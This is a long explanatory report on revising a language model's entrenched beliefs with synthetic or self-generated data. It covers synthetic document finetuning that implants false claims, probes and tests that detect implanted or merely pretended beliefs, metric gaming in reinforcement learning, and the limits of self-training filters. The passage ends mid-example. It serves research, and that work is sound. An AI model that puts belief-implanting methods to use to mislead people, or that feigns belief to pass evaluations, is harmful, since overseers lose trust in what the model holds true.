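# Revising a language model's entrenched beliefs with self-generated or synthetic data

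## What it means for a language model to hold and revise a belief

A large language model is a program that computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a passage. It writes by picking a likely token, appending it and predicting again. Training on a large body of text leaves the model with many claims about the world, such as that Paris is the capital of France and that a cake bakes at about 350°F. Some of these claims are false or out of date, and developers may want to change one without training a new model from scratch. One approach is to train the model further on text that a model has written: its own answers, its criticism of those answers, or documents written to order. It is an open question how far such text can change an entrenched claim, and how the result differs from revision through new evidence.

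In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) took a model that gave the ordinary baking temperature of 350°F and trained it on invented documents until it gave 450°F. The result is an implanted belief, one that experimenters put into a model on purpose.

### Weights and prompts

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model receives the first part of a passage and predicts the next token, and training then adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, to make the token that actually followed more probable (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). The weights come to encode a claim because it helps prediction, not because anything in the procedure marks it as true. For example, a model trained on thousands of recipes predicts better if it puts most of its probability on "350" after the words "preheat the oven to". Fine-tuning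 is any later, smaller round of training. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes several answers to a prompt, people rate them, and training makes answers like the higher-rated ones more likely. Some developers add midtraining, which is further training on documents between pretraining and the final stages.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a fine-tuning method that leaves each original weight matrix unchanged and trains two thin matrices, whose product it adds to the original. The rank is the width of the thin matrices. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 64 has about one million numbers to train, compared with 67 million in the matrix itself. Slocum and colleagues normally used rank 64. When they cut the rank to 1, a single pass over their 40,000 documents worked much worse, but ten passes restored strong results.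 Apparently, a very simple change to the weights can be enough to implant a new claim if training repeats the claim often enough.

A change to a model's weights lasts until further training alters it, whereas a change to the prompt lasts only as long as the text is there, because the model starts each new conversation with no memory of earlier prompts. An operator who writes "cakes bake at 450°F" into the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's text) may well get answers that match, but the model will go back to answering 350°F once the line is deleted. The two kinds of change also differ while the prompt is in place. Slocum and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, false claims by both methods, one claim at a time. The model used most of the claims in related tasks with either method. When the experimenters told it that it had learned something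 false and should answer from common sense and first principles, agreement with the claim fell substantially in the prompted model but only slightly in the trained one.

### What counts as a belief

In this report, a belief is a claim that a model treats as true across what it says, infers and does. A model that believes the right oven temperature is 450°F gives that figure when asked, sets the oven to it when writing a control program, and accounts for the hotter ovens when estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. Philosophers call this kind of definition dispositionalist. In Robert Stalnaker's version, which *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes, someone believes P if she is inclined to act in ways that would generally get her what she wants if P and her other beliefs were true. Some dispositionalists also require dispositions to have conscious experiences. This report's behavioural definition doesn't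 require them and implies nothing about whether a model is conscious.

A belief also doesn't have to be correct. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2025), in *Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning*, use "knowledge" only for correct claims and "belief" for anything the model considers true. They also point out that a model can form a belief that no training document contains. In their made-up example, a model that has read that fish have gills and that swallows fly as if swimming concludes that swallows are fish and have gills. Such errors can arise without any false sentence in the training text, so a developer who looks for one may not find it.

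Some critics think the word "belief" should not be applied to language models at all, because a model only predicts sequences and so does not really know anything. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses the goal of training with how a model reaches it. Evolution selected for reproduction, yet people track the truth in some domains as a by-product. A model might also track the truth, because doing so helps it predict text. Whether a given model does so is an empirical question. They propose four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like (accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use), each of which can be met by degrees.

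A harder objection to answer is that models have only belief-like tendencies, and that these tendencies conflict. One of the models that Slocum and colleagues trained had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law. It applied the law when solving physics problems, but identified it as false when the experimenters asked it to criticise a text that asserted it. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) discusses a theory that would predict such conflicts, in which a language model simulates the many people who wrote its training text. Beliefs would then belong to the simulated writers, and an edit may change the beliefs of one but not the rest. The paper also considers the view that a model resembles a database, which has no aim of keeping its entries consistent. However, it notes that RLHF rewards truthful and non-contradictory answers to some extent,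 which pushes a model towards a single outlook, though nobody knows how far.

The working reply is to ask whether talk of belief predicts anything. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this in three settings: deciding whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. In each setting they took 500 cases and put 16 differently worded questions about every case to the model, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then supposed that one number z between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision their assumption was

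logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(z)

where the logit is the logarithm of the odds and α and β belong to the question. The formula leaves little room for cheating, since the chance of a "yes" can move in only one direction as z rises. Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models the predictions put cases in the right order between 80 and 95% of the time, and a second hidden number brought no detectable improvement. Weaker models fitted the scheme much less well.

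This is good evidence that "belief" is a useful word for what capable models do, with two reservations. First, these beliefs are judgements about a case described in the prompt, such as one patient's record, whereas the baking temperature is a standing claim that the model brings to every conversation, and training is meant to change standing claims. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's judgement shifts while it reasons about a case, so its belief in one conversation can differ from what the same weights produce in another. Second, weaker models fit the description poorly, and some experiments on revising beliefs use small models. The three that Niwa and colleagues used have about seven billion parameters each.

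### Entrenchment

An entrenched belief is one that training has supported so widely that it resists contrary text, argument or further training. The term comes from the logic of belief revision, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) traces to the 1980s. In its dominant model, a believer holds a set of sentences and everything that follows from them, and revises the set by removing whatever contradicts a new sentence and then adding that sentence. Logic alone does not determine what to remove. If a baker believes that cakes burn at 450°F and that her oven's thermometer is accurate, and a perfect cake comes out when the thermometer reads 450°F, she has to give up one of those beliefs. *Revisions of Knowledge Systems Using Epistemic Entrenchment* (Gärdenfors and Makinson, 1988) proposed that believers rank their beliefs and give up the least entrenched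 first. A law of nature normally outranks a single fact because it explains a great deal. In *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision*, Rott describes one belief as more entrenched than another if the believer would keep it on learning that the two cannot both be true. He also proves that this description is too simple, since the standard constructions sometimes drop the more entrenched of two beliefs because of a separate conflict with a third.

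In that theory, the ranking reflects how valuable a belief is to the person who holds it. Entrenchment in a language model, as defined here, reflects how much training text supports a claim, so a misprint copied into ten thousand cookbooks would be well entrenched even though it explains nothing. Entrenchment comes in degrees. Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, ranging from a professional golfer's career decision to an inverse cube law of gravity. The probability a model gave to the false answer before training predicted fairly well how fully it would adopt the claim, with r² near 0.6 on most of their measures. The model's own rating of the claim's plausibility was a weaker predictor.

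Hase and colleagues judge belief revision by the standard of Bayesian reasoning, which requires a new claim to shift the probability of every related claim by an amount that depends on prior beliefs. The usual method of editing a model supplies only an input such as "The Space Needle is in" and the output "London", with no source or supporting evidence. Training doesn't teach the model how to revise beliefs either, because the pretraining text and human ratings are fixed. There is therefore no obvious reason why a few training steps that favour "London" should change related claims in the right proportions. To test this, Hase and colleagues used Wikidata, a public database of facts, to build an artificial world in which a person's place of education made some occupations more likely than others. They trained a language model from scratch on sentences about this world, edited it, and found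 that its probabilities consistently differed from those an ideal Bayesian would have reached. They see some hope in earlier research, which found that models sometimes learn more during fine-tuning from sources that have proved reliable.

### Who wrote the text, and what settles the claim

Synthetic data is training text written by any language model. It is self-generated when the same model writes it and then trains on it. Neither term specifies what determines which claim the text favours. That may be the model's own judgement, an operator's instruction, or outside evidence, which is information about the world that does not come from the model, such as documents, measurements, test results and human labels.

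| Who writes the text | What settles the claim | The cake example |
|---|---|---|
| The model in training | Its own judgement | The model answers the question many times and trains on the answer it gives most often |
| The model in training | Outside evidence | The model reads a page of a baking manual, rewrites it as questions and answers, and trains on those |
| A model, the same or another | An operator's instruction | An operator chooses 450°F, and a model writes thousands of documents in which bakers use it |
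| People | Outside evidence | Developers train on cookbooks and reports of oven tests |

Training a model on its own most frequent answer adds no new information, but it may still change the model. Suppose the question is what temperature to bake a cake at. If the model answers 350°F six times out of ten, this training will make that answer more frequent. If it answers 450°F nine times out of ten, the same training will reinforce the error. A baking manual rewritten by the model reads much like this self-generated text, and may be entirely in the model's words, but it can add new information because its temperature comes from people who have baked cakes.

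Text written on instruction is hard to classify. The claim is new to the model, and the documents may be full of invented studies and quotations that support it, but all of this support traces back to one person's decision. That person may have consulted a cookbook or made the figure up, and the training procedure is the same either way. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) uses this kind of text. It trains a model on many varied model-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. Slocum and colleagues used SDF for the cake experiment. Other companies' models wrote the documents used to train Llama, so the data was synthetic but not self-generated.

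Outside evidence can also enter when the model writes all of the training text. A filter, meaning any rule or judge that decides which generated texts to keep for training, may compare a model's answers with an answer key, and the key then determines the direction of the revision. Niwa and colleagues used a dataset's answers in a similar way. They showed a model a question along with an answer and had it fill in the fact that would lead from one to the other, once for the model's own wrong answer and once for the dataset's right answer. They then trained the model to make the first kind of fact less likely and the second kind more likely. Accuracy rose by up to 9.6 percentage points on questions not used in training, but the model did not correct itself unaided, because the dataset determined which facts to suppress.

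The cake experiment replaces a true belief with a false one, the reverse of correcting an error. Hase and colleagues observe that almost all evaluations of model editing also insert falsehoods, and they cite a 2021 study that found this easier than correcting mistakes. A trainer who implants 450°F works against nearly every recipe the model has read. If a model had instead learned 450°F in pretraining, some of that text would presumably support the error, and how much of the rest supported 350°F would vary from one mistake to the next. Experimenters could implant 450°F and then train the model back to 350°F, but they would be undoing one short training run, and the pretraining data would support the correction. Hase and colleagues worry more generally that results may depend too much on how the experimenter induced the error. They find it more promising to test on facts that changed after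 a model's training data ends, though they doubt that such facts represent old misunderstandings well.

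## Measuring how firmly a belief is held, before and after training

A developer who trains a model to give up a false belief has to measure the belief before and after training, using the same questions both times. Suppose a model is trained to give 350°F as a baking temperature instead of 450°F, and afterwards it gives 450°F in 40% of its answers. Without the earlier measurement, the developer can't tell whether training made that answer much less common or only slightly less common.

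### Belief rate

The simplest measure is the belief rate, the share of a model's responses that agree with a claim. Experimenters ask the model many questions on the subject, and a second language model, the judge, decides which claim each answer supports. Slocum and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet as their judge. They asked open-ended questions, two-option multiple-choice questions, and a harder kind in which the model read two long accounts of the world, one built around the true claim and one around the false claim, and had to reason about which was correct. Open-ended and multiple-choice questions gave similar rates. Models accepted the most obviously false claims much less often when comparing accounts than in the other two formats, so interpreting a belief rate requires knowing which format produced it.

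Their judge threw out ambiguous answers, which can hide a real change. For example, a model might give 100 answers before training, of which 90 support 450°F and 10 support 350°F. After training, nine support 450°F, one supports 350°F and 90 say that it depends on the cake. The belief rate is 90% both times because the ambiguous answers are excluded, although the model has almost stopped asserting the error. Refusals can hide a change in the same way. On events after the end of its training data, the original Llama model declined to answer about half the time and the fine-tuned model about a fifth of the time, but the published rates exclude these refusals. A developer can avoid the problem by reporting supporting, opposing and unclear answers separately. The judge can also misclassify an answer or share a mistaken belief with the model it is judging, and only a person who checks a sample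 of its verdicts will notice.

### Credence and the size of a revision

A belief rate does not show how close a model came to answering differently. If the model always picks its most probable token, it will answer 450°F every time, whether that option has a probability of 0.6 or 0.98. Experimenters who can see the token probabilities can measure this credence directly. They pose a two-option question, read the probability of each option and divide:

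credence in the false claim = p(false option) / (p(false option) + p(true option))

Slocum and colleagues measured prior plausibility in a similar way, using the mean log probability of the false option. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, used a related test from earlier work to check whether training had damaged a model's ability to tell real things from fictional ones. They gave the model a line such as "Is Hogwarts real or fictional? It is" and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word. They averaged over three wordings and three system prompts, because any one wording may bias the answer.

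Dividing by the two options' combined probability hides any probability the model gives to other answers. A model that gives 0.03 to 450°F, 0.01 to 350°F and nearly all the rest to 375°F would get a credence of 0.75 in 450°F. The measure also records the model's answer before any reasoning, and reasoning may change that answer.

Credences should be compared in log-odds, since equal end points can hide very different revisions. Take two models that both finish with a credence of 0.40 in 450°F, one having started at 0.98 and the other at 0.60. With natural logarithms, their shifts are

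ln(0.98/0.02) − ln(0.40/0.60) = 3.89 + 0.41 ≈ 4.3

ln(0.60/0.40) − ln(0.40/0.60) = 0.41 + 0.41 ≈ 0.8

For an ideal Bayesian, a piece of evidence adds the same amount to the log-odds wherever they start. Evidence that moved an ideal Bayesian from 0.98 to 0.40 would have to be about 73 times as probable if 450°F were wrong as if it were right. A move from 0.60 to 0.40 would require evidence only a little over twice as probable. Language models do not update like ideal Bayesians, as Hase and colleagues showed, so the shift in log-odds measures the size of a revision but doesn't explain how it came about. The shift is also sensitive to small differences in credence near certainty. Credences of 0.98 and 0.99 are 0.7 apart in log-odds, almost as far as 0.60 is from 0.40, and a belief rate of 30 answers out of 30 has infinite log-odds.

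### Agreement across neighbouring facts

Perfect self-consistency, meaning that repeated samples all agree, can be a poor guide to whether a model will keep its answer when contradicted. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 995 questions that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model answered correctly in all 30 samples. They then asked the questions again after showing the model the same plausible wrong answer from several supposed AI colleagues, and accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

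Their alternative, Neighbor-Consistency Belief (NCB), also takes into account what the model says about related facts:

S = p₀ × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Here p₀ is the share of samples in which the model answers the target question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are the same shares for m neighbouring questions. The part in brackets, with its exponent, is the geometric mean of the neighbours' shares, which a single low share reduces more than it would an ordinary average. If a model always answers the target correctly and answers four neighbouring questions correctly in 100%, 100%, 90% and 20% of samples, it scores about 0.65, compared with 0.78 using an ordinary average. The score is zero if the model always gets any one neighbouring question wrong.

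Xu and colleagues built neighbourhoods of questions around 2,000 facts, averaging nearly eight questions each. A language model drafted the questions, and human experts voted on which to keep. Some are yes-or-no questions about an attribute or consequence of the right answer, and others are multiple-choice questions that list it with similar candidates. In every sample, one model said that a certain railway began in Belfast, Maine. When asked separately whether Belfast is in Waldo County, which it is, the model said no. The experimenters then added a passage in which "verified records" placed a different stop, Burnham Junction, in that county, and the model named Burnham Junction as the start of the line.

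To test whether the score predicts such collapses in general, they compared the 35% of questions with the highest NCB scores to the 35% with the lowest, using only questions with perfect self-consistency. Under pressure from simulated peers, accuracy across four models fell by 11 to 19% on the high-scoring questions and by 23 to 29% on the low-scoring ones. The score clearly helps predict which answers will hold up, beyond what self-consistency shows, though many high-scoring answers still changed.

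It is less clear what the score measures. When another model rated the facts' popularity on a ten-point scale, the median was about 7 for high-scoring facts and about 4 for low-scoring ones. That fits the idea that wide support in the training text entrenches a claim, but it doesn't show whether agreement among neighbours matters beyond popularity. A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions also gets a middling score. The accuracy figures exclude refusals, which were more common on low-scoring facts in one reasoning model.

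NCB counts agreement with correct answers, so it does not measure how entrenched an error is. A model with an entrenched belief in 450°F would score zero on the target question. To measure the strength of that belief, one would have to write the answers that would be right if cakes did bake at 450°F and count how often the model gives them. Xu and colleagues' stress tests also put the contrary text in the prompt, so they do not show whether a high score predicts resistance to further training.

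### How plausible the new claim is

How hard a belief is to revise depends on the new claim as well as the old belief. Slocum and colleagues sorted their false claims into four classes by how much of a model's knowledge each claim contradicts.

| Class | Example of a false claim | What stands against it |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 | No training text, and the claim may sound plausible from the start |
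| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | Training text about the event, but no basic knowledge of the world |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, once someone looks closely |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |

False claims about events after the model's cutoff hardly test revision, since the model has no contrary belief to give up. The belief rate for these claims is also often high before training. The experimenters chose surprising true events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and before training the model often rated the false version, in which the event never happened, as more likely. A high belief rate after training is impressive here only if the rate was low before.

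The experimenters sorted false claims into rough classes, ranked by how badly the claims clash with the truth. Corrections need a different ranking, based on how badly the truth clashes with what the model has learned. A true claim can be as hard for the model to accept as an egregious falsehood if its other beliefs all fit the error.

### Generality

A model might pass any of the direct tests by repeating a sentence it has learned. Slocum and colleagues therefore measured belief depth on three axes: generality, robustness and internal representation. Generality is whether the model uses a claim in tasks that do not mention it, and they tested it in three ways. Downstream tasks are practical jobs with tools and realistic requirements, such as writing code for a smart oven or building a web page with a sample recipe. Causal implication questions are about a direct consequence of the claim,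 such as which temperature safety rules a commercial bakery should follow. Fermi estimates are rough calculations of an unknown quantity, such as that bakery's maintenance costs, from several assumed ones. For all three, the judge decided whether a response fitted the false claim or the true one better, and skipped unclear cases.

Fermi estimates are the furthest from direct recall, but a model can seem to pass one by mentioning the claim without using it. One implanted claim held that traders unconsciously place their orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. In a sample response that Slocum and colleagues published, the trained model estimates the tuition revenue of university programmes that combine psychology and finance. It cites the invented Fibonacci research as a reason for the programmes' growth, then multiplies 14 programmes by 68 students by a tuition fee, and no step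 of the multiplication uses the claim. A judge looking for agreement could easily count this as belief, but training on documents about one subject also makes models mention that subject more often. If the claim implies a different number, comparing the estimates before and after training would be a stricter test.

Generality doesn't distinguish belief from playing along either, because models also use most claims that appear only in the prompt. The clearest example is a control in which Slocum and colleagues took a model that hadn't been trained on the claim and told it to pretend the claim was true. The model did well on open-ended and multiple-choice questions, but it agreed with the claim less when they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning.

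### Robustness

Robustness tests apply that kind of pressure on purpose. Experimenters add to the ordinary open-ended questions an adversarial prompt, the warning described earlier that the model has learned something false. They then measure how far the belief rate falls from its first value. More detailed versions of the warning also tell the model that some of its recent answers supported a false belief, or that it should doubt even what it deeply believes.

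In the critique test, experimenters get the model to assert the claim, then ask it to identify what is false in that text and answer the original question again. They present the text either as the model's own or as a different model's. Attributing it to a different model made the model somewhat better at finding the falsehood in some cases. One trained model believed that Kansas voters had passed an amendment removing abortion protections in August 2022, when they had rejected it. When told that a different model with false beliefs had written the passage, it raised a confused objection about whether a six-week abortion ban was still blocked, then repeated that the amendment had passed.

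In the debate test, Claude 4 Sonnet argues against the model over four turns by pointing out contradictions that follow from the claim. The test is only as rigorous as the opponent's arguments. In the published debate with the model trained on the Kansas claim, the opponent keeps asking how a vote of 52% to 48% could have had such decisive consequences. It never tells the model that the amendment failed, so the model can answer every objection without conceding anything.

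A harder test is to show the model contrary evidence. Slocum and colleagues put models in a simulated setting where a web search returned a full account of the true facts, and belief in the implanted claim fell substantially. This drop is hard to interpret because, in a control where the search returned the false account instead, the original model moved towards the falsehood by a similar amount for most kinds of claim, although it had never been trained on it. The test mostly measures how far a model defers to what it reads, and a developer who leaves out the control could mistake that deference for shallow belief.

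Another way to put pressure on a belief is to have the model reason for longer. The experimenters tried this with Qwen3-32B, which is trained to reason at length before it answers. They asked it to look for contradictions with other facts as it reasoned, and varied the length of its reasoning up to about 1,200 tokens, beyond which it only repeated itself. Longer reasoning made little difference, but they suggest that current training may not reward models for questioning what they firmly believe. If so, a model could keep a belief through a long chain of reasoning because it lacks the skill to examine that belief.

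A model that is only pretending to believe a claim might still pass any of these tests. Slocum and colleagues tried to detect pretending with scenarios in which an answer based on the false claim would cause real harm, so that the claim conflicted with another of the model's goals. A model told to pretend gave such answers much less often than a trained one did, for subtle claims and for claims about events before the cutoff. The method works only if the model's reluctance to cause harm is stronger than its willingness to stay in a role, which a developer would have to check for each model.

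### Truth probes

A model may learn to assert a claim and still represent it internally as false. A truth probe tests for this using the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes as it processes text. Slocum and colleagues recorded activations at one middle layer of Llama 70B for 200 true and false statements of general knowledge, and fitted a logistic regression to tell them apart. The regression converts a weighted sum of the activations into a probability that a statement is true. They then applied the probe to statements about the implanted claim. The model passed if the probe classified the implanted falsehood as true and the original truth as false.

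Models that were only given the claim in their prompt also passed this standard probe for most kinds of claim. These models often dropped the claim under pressure, so the probe must at least partly measure what the model treats as true in the current context.

The adversarial probe is a stricter test because it is trained on other implanted claims. The experimenters implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, and added 20 subjects on which they had not trained the model. They trained a probe to classify claims as true or false on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each subject. If no such probe can identify an implanted claim as false, the model represents that claim in a way that a linear classifier cannot distinguish from ordinary knowledge. The probes detected all but the most plausible implanted falsehoods.

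However, detecting an implanted claim doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. Implanted claims come from model-written documents and recent training, and a probe may pick up traces of either. The 20 implanted true claims help guard against this, since a probe that only flagged synthetic text would misclassify them. When Slocum and colleagues left them out, the probe identified false claims about events before the cutoff more easily. They also broke one adversarial probe down into interpretable features, some of which responded to hypothetical scenarios and others to how ordinary a text seemed. The synthetic documents used words of surprise far more often than normal web pages do, and the probe may have relied on that difference. Failure to detect a claim is also limited evidence of belief, because a linear probe cannot find a difference that is present only in a non-linear combination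 of activations.

### Falsity words in the middle layers

Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned models on documents about thousands of false facts, each preceded by a tag in the prompt that stated the fact. They hoped the model would then believe any new fact placed in the tag. Because the model might only have learned to follow the tag, they looked for signs that it internally represented the fact as false.

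Their instrument, the Jacobian lens, translates a middle layer's activations into words. For layer l with activation hₗ, it uses a fitted matrix Jₗ that approximates how changes at that layer affect the final one:

word scores at layer l = U · norm(Jₗhₗ)

Here norm is the model's final rescaling step and U is the matrix it normally uses to turn its last activations into scores for each token. The experimenters measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong", "incorrect" and "mistaken" appeared in this readout, along with Chinese equivalents that Qwen models tend to use, and averaged over the tokens of a response. The readout gave the expected results on known cases. It was high when the original Qwen3-8B processed a false fact. In a model trained by SDF on a single false fact, it was high for other false facts but not for that one. In the model trained with tags, it was similar for a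 false fact in the tag and a true one.

A low reading means only that these particular words were weak, and a model might represent doubt in some other way. Sutradhar and Roger also fitted the lens to the original model and then used it on the fine-tuned ones, whose layers may work slightly differently. The original model would not write responses that accepted the false facts, so to compare the models, they had it process text written by the model trained with tags. Part of the original model's high reading may therefore come from processing another model's assertions.

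They wanted this readout because their reinforcement learning had rewarded almost exactly what their belief rate measured. The rate counted only responses that acted on the fact without citing the prompt as its source, and in training a judge had read each whole response, including the model's reasoning, to reward nearly the same behaviour. The belief rate rose, but this would be expected whether the model had come to believe the facts or had learned to stop mentioning the tag. The main evaluations used different kinds of questions from the training, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that high rates may still overstate belief depth.

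Milder versions of this problem arise without any reward. Slocum and colleagues had a model write 20 system prompts for each claim and reported results for the one that scored best when the model compared the two accounts. They also developed their SDF procedure through repeated trials on Llama 3.3 70B. The procedure later scored higher on that model than on the other open-weight models they tried, and they could not tell whether those trials were the reason. Developers can limit the problem by setting one test aside and running it only after they have settled on a training method.

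## Training a model on its own output with no outside information

If a model gives 450°F in 90% of its answers about baking a cake, about 90% of the answers in the training data it writes will also be 450°F. Fine-tuning on all of that data should leave the belief unchanged. Correcting the error requires some way to favour the less common answer, and without outside evidence the only one available is the model's own judgement.

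### Why it should fail

Fine-tuning on a text x moves the weights in the direction that makes x more probable, the gradient ∇ log p(x). When the model itself writes the text, each x turns up with probability p(x), so the average direction is

Σ p(x) ∇ log p(x) = Σ ∇p(x) = ∇ Σ p(x) = ∇ 1 = 0

The first step holds because ∇ log p = ∇p / p, and the last because probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are. In the cake example, let s be the log-odds of 450°F against 350°F. Every sampled "450°F" raises s by 0.1, and every sampled "350°F" lowers it by 0.9. The decrease is nine times as large but happens one ninth as often, so the changes cancel on average.

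The updates cancel only on average, and only at the weights that generated the text. Any single batch will still push the weights in a random direction. Developers also often sample at a lower temperature, which exaggerates the model's preferences, so the updates no longer cancel and instead favour the common answer. At a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them, the probability of a one-token answer rises from 90% to nearly 99%.

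A second argument comes from information theory. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, state the data processing inequality: if some source W produces data X, no transformation of X into Y can increase the information about W. The generated text depends on the world only through the model's weights, which gives a chain:

world → weights → generated text

I(generated text; world) ≤ I(weights; world)

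Here *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Retraining computes the new weights from the old weights, the generated text and some random numbers, so the new weights can't hold more information about the world than the old ones. This limit no longer applies if someone uses an answer key or an oven test to choose which texts to keep, because that choice can add outside information.

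### Consequences the model has not worked out

The inequality limits the information in the weights, but training can still change which answers the model gives. A model that can't give Charlie Chaplin's age at death may answer correctly once the prompt includes the years of his birth and death. If it can recall both years when asked for them, its weights already contain the information needed, and it could write out the subtraction, train on the result, and afterwards give his age directly.

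Classical information theory can't measure this gain because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted coded messages, which carry a great deal of information about an opponent's plans but none that a reader without the key can use. The paper defines information as what a limited set of predictors can extract. It concludes that computation, such as decryption, can create usable information, so the data processing inequality doesn't hold. *Data Checklist* (2024) keeps the inequality and says that processing only makes existing information more usable. The disagreement is mostly about wording, since on both accounts a model could benefit from training on what it has worked out.

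Finzi and colleagues try to measure how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from a dataset, a quantity they call epiplexity. In one experiment they trained language models to predict the output of cellular automata, simple programs that repeatedly update a row of cells according to each cell's neighbours. The models learned the patterns from one rule almost at once and never learned to predict the output of another. With a third rule, they kept improving as training went on and absorbed a lot of structure. The three programs are about equally short and use the same amount of computation, so running a computation can produce material worth learning from but doesn't always.

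They also discuss AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without learning from human games. The analogy with factual beliefs is weak. The rules of chess determine which moves win, so a player can find them by calculation alone. But a model's other beliefs may not imply the correct baking temperature. If its beliefs about recipes, ovens and browning all fit 450°F, more computation will only yield more consequences of the error.

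### How good a filter has to be

Developers who train models on their own output nearly always filter it first. Suppose a filter keeps text x with probability w(x). The average training step then becomes

Σ p(x) w(x) ∇ log p(x) = ∇ Σ p(x) w(x)

which is the direction that increases the share of the model's output that passes the filter. The filter alone therefore settles the direction of change, and self-training can only correct an error if the filter favours the truth.

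Even a fairly good filter may not favour it enough. Say a model gives the right answer 10% of the time, and a filter keeps 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Of 100 answers, it keeps 8 of the 10 that are right and 18 of the 90 that are wrong, so the kept set is only 31% right. In general,

odds of a right answer after filtering = odds before × (share of right answers kept / share of wrong answers kept)

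which here is 1/9 × 4 = 4/9. The ratio has to exceed 9 before right answers make up half the training data. A stricter filter can manage this even if it wastes good text. One that keeps 40% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones has a ratio of 20, and 69% of what it keeps is right.

Majority voting, which keeps only the most common answer, makes matters worse for this model. Suppose it answers 350°F, which is right, 10% of the time and 450°F the rest of the time. The right answer will then win a majority of 15 samples only about three times in 100,000, and even less often with more samples. If the wrong answers are instead scattered over many temperatures, none with a share above 5%, then 350°F is the most common answer even at 10%, and a large enough vote will usually select it.

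Training on the 31% set and filtering again adds no evidence about which answer is right, because the filter has no new information in the second round. If each round multiplied the odds by four, as the first did, they would go from 4/9 to 16/9 and then to 64/9, and the right answer would reach 64% in the second round and 88% in the third. But if the filter always gives the same result for the same answer, the errors that passed once will pass again and the share will stay at 31%. If its results vary from sample to sample, the share will rise, but it would rise just as steadily for a wrong answer that the filter happened to pass more often. In both cases, the filter's evidence justifies only the move from 10% to 31%, and filtering again counts that evidence twice.

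These examples assume a filter that is better than the model. When the model judges its own answers, whether with a yes-or-no question or a written critique, an entrenched error may also distort its judgments. If the model keeps 80% of the wrong 450°F answers and 20% of the correct 350°F ones, a single round cuts the share of correct answers from 10% to under 3%.

### Recognising an answer the model does not give

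A model can usefully filter its own output only if it recognises right answers more reliably than it produces them. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) formalised this difference as the generation-verification gap and found that it largely determines whether self-improvement works. One version of the gap grew steadily with pretraining compute.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied how the gap between verifying and producing an answer arises for facts. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and fine-tuned eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. During training, they tested whether a model could produce the answer, and whether it would accept the right answer and reject a wrong one. In every model family, the ability to verify came first, so there was a period when a model could verify facts that it could hardly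 ever produce. When training switched to unrelated facts, the ability to produce the answers collapsed, while the ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off higher. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar order on real data. They could both produce and verify widely reported facts, such as share prices, but could often only verify less widely reported ones.

Self-training is most likely to work when the model has half-learned or half-forgotten a truth. A few of its samples state the truth, the model identifies them as correct, and training on them makes the truth more common in its output.

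A third experiment by Davidson and colleagues is closer to revising a belief, and its result is less encouraging. After a model had learned a fact, they rewrote every paraphrase with a new answer and continued training. The model stopped producing the old answer but still accepted it as correct, along with the new one. They call this a multi-verse state and attribute it to the fact that the training data never included a statement that the old answer was wrong. If a model in this state were used to filter training data, it would keep both answers at about the same rate, a ratio of 1, so their proportions in the data would not change.

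### Deductive Closure Training

Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, built a filter that uses what the model believes about related facts, instead of asking about one answer at a time. The deductive closure of a set of statements is everything that follows from them. The method trains a model towards asserting a set of statements that is consistent and includes everything that follows from it.

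In the version without outside information, the model first writes seed statements. The experimenters prompted Llama 2 7B, a small model, ten times for ten varied claims and removed the duplicates. For each seed, the model then writes statements that the seed implies and statements that contradict it. Given a few labelled examples in the prompt, the model rates how likely each statement is to be true, using the relative probabilities it assigns to the words "true" and "false".

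The next step is to mark the seed and its neighbours true or false together. If the seed is marked true, its implications must also be marked true and the statements that contradict it must be marked false. If the seed is marked false, its neighbours can be marked either way. Among the assignments that obey these rules, the procedure selects the one with the highest product of probabilities. The experimenters then fine-tune the model on the statements marked true. For fact-checking tasks, they also train it to label the rejected statements false.

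Suppose the seed is "Cakes bake at 450°F", which the model rates 0.6. It rates an implication, "Cakes need a hotter oven than roast chicken", at 0.2, and a contradiction, "Most cake recipes call for 350°F", at 0.8. The best consistent assignments are

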